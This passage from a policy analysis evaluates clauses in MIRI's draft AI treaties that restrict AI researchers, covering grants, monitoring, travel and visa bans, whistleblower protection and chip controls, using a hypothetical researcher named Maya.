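Both the grants and the visas depended on the home state's permission, or at least its indifference. No foreign programme could have paid Iran's weapons scientists to study solar panels, because Iran would have treated them as traitors. Inducements are therefore a realistic alternative to an exit ban, which a state imposes on its own experts, but rarely to killing a rival's. (This does not make killing lawful, since the test for it is different.)

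Payments also do little for people who are not looking for money. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, who said he would work on an Iranian bomb if asked, could not be bought. Other scientists mainly want resources or respect. Song-Chun Zhu left the University of California, Los Angeles, for Beijing in 2020. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, China offered him a lavishly funded AI institute, while in the United States his ideas were marginal and his background had drawn suspicion. Computing time and an end to the suspicion might have addressed those complaints, but a retention bonus would not have.

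Paying scientists to stay in their own country does not prevent them from teaching foreigners there. Parrish and Robinson (2000) warned that foreigners who came to train in the former Soviet states were increasingly taking knowledge out with them. In 1998 Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg for this reason.

A single scientist can sometimes be enough to pass on weapons technology. According to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011), Iran apparently hired Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had worked for three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute, to help with detonators. He denies helping Iran's nuclear programme and says his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

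Suppose each of 300 experts independently has a 1 percent chance of joining a rival. The chance that at least one joins is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If grants halve each person's risk, as the Russian survey loosely suggests they might, that chance is still 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78 percent, though the expected number of departures falls from three to one and a half. The grants would therefore help a lot if the rival needs a whole team, but only a little if it needs a single teacher. Some experts also get out despite exit bans, so to justify a ban, a government would have to show that it reduces the risk much further than grants do.

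### What it would cost to keep AI researchers

The Soviet grants were cheap because the scientists' alternative was $100 a month. Leading AI researchers, by contrast, are among the best-paid employees in the world. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million a year per employee. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had agreed to pay one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years.

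The table shows each figure multiplied by 150 people and by 300. The first number is the upper end of David Luan's estimate of how many people he would trust to build a frontier model, and the second allows for people he overlooked. The signing bonus is spread over four years.

| Pay to match | Per person, per year | 150 people | 300 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's average stock award | $1.5 million | $225 million | $450 million |
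| Meta's signing bonus, as Altman described it | $25 million | $3.75 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Deitke's reported package | $62.5 million | $9.4 billion | $18.75 billion |

The lowest row is too low for the most sought-after people, because it averages over all of OpenAI's staff and leaves out salaries. The highest is almost certainly too high, since few researchers get such offers. Even so, paying 300 people the middle rate for one year would cost more than four times what the ISTC has spent in total.

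A government would rarely have to pay all of this. As long as AI companies are free to hire, they already pay these people to stay, and the state would only have to outbid a hostile programme for the few people that programme approached. If 15 of the 300 received an offer on Deitke's terms, matching all 15 would cost about $940 million a year. But anyone could then raise their pay by seeking an offer from a hostile state. A fixed stipend for everyone with the relevant expertise would avoid this, but it would also go to many who never meant to leave.

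If an agreement closed frontier projects altogether, companies would stop bidding for people to do the banned work. Those people's pay would probably fall, and the state would compete for them mainly with the rest of the software industry and with countries outside the agreement. At $1.5 million each a year, keeping 300 people in safe and interesting work for five years would cost $2.25 billion. A government that could afford this but confiscated passports instead would find it hard to argue that the confiscation was necessary.

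## Judging the clauses on researchers in an AI agreement

Governments have mostly restricted scientists one country at a time. Under an international AI agreement, many governments would restrict the same people at once, making the restrictions more effective and leaving those people fewer places to go. The most developed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. MIRI wants to halt work towards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) until someone can build it safely.

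MIRI has published two draft agreements. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create a world agency with inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) replaces the agency with a coalition led by the United States and China. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has also written a commentary on countries that stay outside an agreement. It includes several measures against researchers that are in neither draft, so a state that signed the November draft would not have agreed to them.

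### Why MIRI would restrict researchers

Both drafts rely mainly on controlling chips. They ban training runs above 10^24 operations, and inspectors would monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on chips would not hold without it. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year, so the same chips can do more. Some advances also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years of normal progress in one step. An entirely different approach to AI might hardly need special chips.

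The commentary applies the argument about research to researchers as well. A single reckless project outside the agreement could kill everyone, including people in the countries that complied. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful who moved to a non-party state could greatly strengthen its programme.

If this is right, the harm is great enough to outweigh almost any burden on one person. The checklist's question about burden then rules out very little, so a judge has to rely on its other questions, especially whether the rule is precise, whether it works and whether a milder one would be enough. Preventing mass death is clearly a permitted aim. But the agreement would not override human rights treaties, because only obligations under the UN Charter have that priority.

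The commentary also weakens its own case for restricting researchers by arguing that a country without large numbers of AI chips could not train frontier models in a reasonable time. If so, researchers who move abroad are most dangerous in countries where chip controls have already failed.

### Verdicts on the clauses

| Clause | Where it appears | Verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of restricted research | Article VIII of both drafts | Defensible if rewritten | Too vague to punish people under |
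| Ban on funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned work | Article VIII of both drafts | Defensible if rewritten | Could cover knowledge already in print |
| Interviews | Article IX of both drafts | Defensible if rewritten | Few safeguards for the researcher |
| Monitoring of jobs | Article IX of both drafts | Defensible if rewritten | No limit on numbers or duration |
| Monitoring of whereabouts | Article IX of the earlier draft | Not defensible | A milder measure does nearly as well |
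| Discouraged travel | Commentary | Defensible as advice only | Could turn into an exit ban |
| Arrest for banned work abroad | Commentary | Defensible if rewritten | Unclear whom it covers |
| Visa bans | Article XII of both drafts, more widely in the commentary | Not defensible against a whole nationality | Keeps experts in the wrong country |
| Paid placements | Commentary | Defensible | Nobody has to pay for them |
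| Protection of whistleblowers | Article X of both drafts | Defensible | Relies on states to honour it |
| Crime against humanity | Footnote to both drafts | Not defensible | Does not fit the crime |

The case of a hypothetical researcher, Maya, illustrates how these clauses would work. She spent five years training frontier models, has left her company, and has an offer from a university in a non-party state. She would teach machine learning to master's students and build models that find tumours in lung scans. That country has a few hundred AI chips and no known superintelligence project. Maya is a citizen of a party state, where her parents still live.

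### What counts as restricted research

Restricted research is research that the parties would have to monitor or ban. In Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It*, this includes any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI more capable, or cheaper to develop or use. It also includes all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, so the parties would have to at least monitor a student's thesis on logical reasoning by computer.

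The November draft is much narrower. It covers research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and exempts work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

Maya's tumour detector is therefore exempt, but her research might not be if she finds a way to train the detector at half the cost. The same method might work on a language model, so whether her research is legal depends on what other people could do with the result, which she cannot know when she starts.

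A Research Controls division would settle such cases and could also move the boundary. Under the earlier draft, the agency's head could change it immediately, for thirty days, if waiting posed a security risk. Work that was legal on Monday could then be illegal on Tuesday. Quick changes make sense for inspectors who need to stop an experiment, but not for courts, because the civil rights treaty forbids punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it. Better wording would be:

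The agreement restricts research only if a published list names the method and the scale of the experiment. Each entry gives the evidence of danger and expires after a year unless the parties renew it. Officials may halt an experiment at once in an emergency, but courts may punish only work that continues after notice. Work that the Research Controls division has approved in writing is not an offence.

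### Helping, teaching and publishing

Under both drafts, the parties must not assist banned research, including by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. This duty binds states, but the commentary treats it as following individuals wherever they go. The November draft requires states only to prevent banned research within their jurisdiction, so Maya would break the law by teaching abroad only if her own country had passed a statute against it.

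The bans on funding and hosting are easy to defend because they stop a company from moving a forbidden project to another country. The ban on teaching is harder to justify. Most of what Maya would tell master's students is already in textbooks, so barring her from teaching would keep little from them. The Dutch exemption for coursework before the research stage is a good model.

In the United States, a ban on publishing might not survive in court. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk on an early version of the treaty, describes the law as ambiguous. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before higher courts could rule. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein won rulings that the source code of his encryption program was protected speech, but the appeals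 court later withdrew its judgment. The MIRI Technical Governance Team examined the same risk in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). A narrower clause would have a better chance:

> The ban on teaching and publishing covers unpublished details of a listed method and practical training in its use, but not anything lawfully published before the method was listed.

### Interviews and monitoring

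Inspectors could interview anyone who used to do restricted research or now works on something close to it. In the earlier draft, the inspectors would come from the world agency. In the November draft, they would be American and Chinese officials, and the researcher's home state could oversee the interviews. This oversight helps protect the researcher from foreign officials, but not from the home state.

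Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check that countries are keeping to a research ban, some of them harsher than anything in the drafts. They include sting operations and lie detectors, although Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. A test that wrongly flagged 10 percent of 5,000 honest researchers would put 500 of them under suspicion. Scher's version of search warrants, which an international judge would have to approve, is much better. Interviews need similar protection:

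> Interviews are voluntary unless a judge finds specific evidence of a violation. The researcher may bring a lawyer and refuse to answer questions that could incriminate them. Interviewers use no lie detectors and ask only about work done after the agreement took effect.

Officials could reasonably ask Maya for an interview before she leaves and a video call once a year. They could not make her answer once she was abroad, but if she refused, they would know to look more closely at her.

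The monitoring clause doesn't limit how many people it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and leading chip companies employ around a million. A government could monitor 5,000 people with a simple register, but it would need a surveillance system to monitor a million.

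The November draft cites a precedent for monitoring jobs, the science centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists. But those scientists accepted checks on their projects in return for grants, so the centre is a precedent for attaching conditions to money rather than for monitoring people who receive none.

The earlier draft would also monitor researchers' "whereabouts", according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*. MIRI was right to drop this in November. An engineer can work on an algorithm from a beach or a basement, so a record of their location reveals little about their research and a great deal about their private life. Where someone works is more useful and less intrusive:

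> A person who has worked on a listed method in the past two years must report a new employer within thirty days. The register is confidential, and the duty ends automatically after two years.

Maya would have to fill in a form naming the university. This would take her very little effort and give her government the information it most needs.

### Travel, arrest and visas

The commentary proposes discouraging AI researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to "rogue states", and compares this to what the US government already does for staff of important research offices. A warning is acceptable, since Maya can weigh it and still go. But if her government enforces the warning through her employer or her passport, it becomes an exit ban. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Russia's automatic exit bans on people who knew secrets.

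In the 2025 talk, Scher anticipates the objection that researchers should have freedom of movement, and replies that the United States already tries hard to stop intelligence and military staff from defecting. This is a precedent, but a limited one, because those people chose to work for the state and knew the conditions. Maya worked for a company that made a commercial product, and nobody had restricted her research when she took the job.

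Her government should therefore base its decision on the job rather than the country. On the facts so far, it has no reason to stop her from teaching or reading lung scans. If it had evidence that the university was recruiting for a secret frontier project, it could prohibit that job and pay her while the prohibition lasted. It should consider an exit ban only if she had no ties that would give her a reason to obey the prohibition.

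The commentary also says researchers should know that they risk arrest if they cross the parties' red lines, even in a non-party state. Such arrests can be lawful. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to apply its criminal law to its own citizens anywhere in the world, so a German who made nerve gas in a country outside the convention would still be breaking German law. This principle does not justify arresting a citizen of the non-party state at an airport for work that was legal at home.

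A threat of arrest may also stop people from coming back. If Maya's university asked her to help train a general-purpose model and she agreed, she could not visit her parents without risking prison. She might then stay for good and keep working on the project. The law should give her a way out:

> Each party makes it an offence for its citizens to knowingly take part in banned research anywhere. Holding a job in a non-party state is not an offence. A citizen who leaves a banned project and reports it within ninety days is free from prosecution.

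Both drafts list visa bans among the steps a state should normally take before it sabotages or attacks a superintelligence project. The commentary proposes using them more widely, to press countries with many advanced chips to join the agreement.

Banning everyone from such a country would be a poor way to deny it talent, because the ban would keep its researchers at home, where its projects could hire them. Under such a ban, one of Maya's doctoral students could not leave for a safer job in a state that has joined the agreement. Expelling Qian Xuesen sent one expert to a rival, while a general visa ban would trap many experts there. Parties should ban only named people who direct or finance a banned project, give reasons for each ban, and admit anyone who wants to leave such a project.

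Article XII also permits military action as a last resort. The measures it lists are aimed at hardware and facilities, but the list is open-ended, and states must limit harm to civilians only where this is practical and the mission allows. Maya's office might be next to the cluster. Given the killings in Iran, drafters should add a sentence stating that no party may target people for what they know or research, and that the law of armed conflict applies in full.

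### Placements, whistleblowers and crimes against humanity

The commentary proposes funded placements in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make it more expensive for a rogue state to hire them. Scher and colleagues mention incentives too, but neither draft obliges anyone to pay. Placements for all 5,000 people at $200,000 each would cost $1 billion a year. Maya could accept a placement or go abroad, so the measure passes every test on the checklist. The agreement should require states to offer placements before they restrict anyone's later work.

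Some placements would be in AI safety, where people like Maya would keep their skills in practice. Grants to weapons institutes had the same problem, but it seems worth accepting here because the purpose of the halt is to make progress on safety.

Whistleblowers get the strongest protection in either draft. States must offer them and their families asylum and safe travel, and may not punish them with dismissal, prison or limits on movement. If Maya discovered a secret project at her university, she could report it and leave the country with her family. Scher and colleagues recognise that refugee law may need an amendment to cover such cases. This is probably also the most effective clause on researchers, since a whistleblower can reveal a project whose chips inspectors have missed.

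A footnote in both drafts suggests extending the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". (The footnote dates the Rome Statute, which defines these crimes, to 1988, but states adopted it in 1998.) Under the statute, a crime against humanity must be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the accused must know about the attack. Nearly all AI researchers believe that their work will help people, or at least not kill them. Even if they are wrong, misjudging a risk is different from attacking a population.

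The label would also weaken the other clauses, because someone who faces the gravest charge in international law is less likely to confess or inform on a project. Neither the United States nor China has joined the International Criminal Court, which tries these crimes. An ordinary criminal offence that required proof of intent to carry out listed research would be a better deterrent.

### Objections to restricting research at all

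The drafts restrict experiments, teaching and publication rather than thoughts, though some people object that a committee would decide what others may think. The drafts come close to that in requiring each state to set up secure means for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries". A researcher who thought of a better training method while travelling would have had a restricted idea by accident. The agreement should state that having or reporting such an idea is never an offence.

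Scher and colleagues answer the broader charge of authoritarianism by comparing the agreement with what might happen without it. They fear that a company could build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That is a serious reason to want an agreement, but it does not justify any particular clause, since the agreement could work without the worst ones. Scher's 2026 paper accepts that governments could misuse verification for political repression. An appeal to judges outside the Research Controls division would make such misuse harder.

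Vague boundaries could also harm the research the agreement is meant to make time for. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a critique that refers to MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the line between safety and capability research is thin. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, may show how to make the model both safer and stronger. Monitoring such work without banning it, and publishing a list of what is allowed, would partly address the problem. The November draft would already limit medium-scale training to approved methods.

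The clauses would burden people from excluded countries, who have little influence over whether their governments join. MIRI hopes that access to chips will persuade those governments. Universities that fear breaking the ban on teaching may also turn away every applicant from a non-party state, as some Dutch universities did with Iranians. Restrictions should therefore depend on the project, and each party should publish how many people it refuses, by nationality.

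Past research bans have a mixed record.

| Restriction | What it achieved | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls on cryptography, from 1954 | Companies exported weaker encryption for years | Free encryption software spread online in the 1990s, and most controls ended by 2000 |
| US secrecy on nuclear weapons data, from 1946 | Made designs harder to get | Spies and independent work got round it |
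| Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975 | Banned a whole class of weapons | The Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on them |
| Scientists' pause on some genetic engineering, 1974 | Gave time to agree on safety rules | It was voluntary |
| US pause in funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, 2014 to 2017 | Stopped much federally funded work | It did not bind private or foreign funders |

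Like cryptography, AI research can produce a result that is just a short piece of text, which is almost impossible to take back, but like nuclear weapons, it needs equipment that inspectors can find. The Soviet case is the most worrying for MIRI because a state that had signed committed the violation without any scientist moving abroad. Western governments learned how large that programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989. His defection supports protecting whistleblowers and casts doubt on travel limits, which would have kept him at home.

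None of these bans was completely effective, and MIRI argues that a single failure could be fatal. A research ban should be judged by how much time it gains for work on safety, because it cannot guarantee that nobody will ever build superintelligence.

### Controls on chips or on people

Chip controls alone could achieve a lot at first. Few factories make advanced AI chips, large data centres are hard to hide, and a country's existing chips would wear out if it could not buy new ones. These controls also leave Maya free to go where she likes.

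Limits on computing power have two main gaps. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers, a developer could exceed 10^26 operations with less than $4 billion of hardware by linking many clusters, each too small to trigger monitoring. Tracking chips and limiting unregistered hardware would help close this gap without restricting researchers. The other gap is algorithmic progress, which makes each hidden chip more useful. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s. Inspectors would not see experiments that small, although many ideas that work at that scale fail at a larger one.

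Sixteen H100s, the most the drafts allow without monitoring, can do about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year if they run at 40 percent of peak speed. If training a dangerous model takes *C* operations today (the real value is unknown) and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, chip limits would stop being enough after roughly ln(*C* / (2 × 10^23)) / ln *r* years, when such a cluster could train the model within a year.

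| Operations needed today | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 10-fold a year | Falls 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 10^26 | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^27 | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |

Scher and colleagues use the slowest rate. The fastest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 analysis by the MIRI Technical Governance Team.

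A research ban would slow these rates. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If work fell to 10 percent and progress slowed in proportion, 5.7 years would become 57. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers who carried on would pursue the most promising ideas first, but it is still the best argument for restricting research. Most of it would come from banning experiments in the countries where nearly all of them happen now, and very little from tracking Maya.

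Once dangerous training fits on hardware that inspectors cannot find, enforcement depends on monitoring people, because they would be the only part of a secret project that a government could still watch. This works only while projects need people. Scher expects AI systems to take over much or perhaps all of the research, and writes that once they are good enough "only compute is needed". If the forecast of automated research by 2027 is right, models could replace researchers before training needs so little hardware that it can be hidden. An agreement signed earlier might prevent this by stopping the models from improving.

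Drafters could specify that restrictions on individuals, beyond the register and voluntary interviews, begin only when inspectors estimate that dangerous training could fit on an unmonitored cluster within two years. The restrictions would end when widely available models can do the same research.

### Proposals that leave researchers alone

Other proposals from 2025 and 2026 restrict researchers less, or not at all. Frazier would offer AI experts voluntary protection, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs would limit cooling-off periods to people with publicly funded training.

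Newer proposals focus on research by machines. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank that assessed their argument. One of IFP's recommendations is that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for managing the risks of automated research and on the technical means to verify compliance.

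Such rules would mainly limit what companies let their models do. Inspectors would check the use of chips and models, and a company could break the rules without any of its researchers moving abroad. Scher also points out that monitoring a model raises far fewer human rights problems than monitoring a person. Maya could take the university post, teach her course and publish her work on lung scans. Her new employer would face limits only if it used AI agents to develop stronger AI, and only if its country had joined the agreement or depended on monitored chips abroad.
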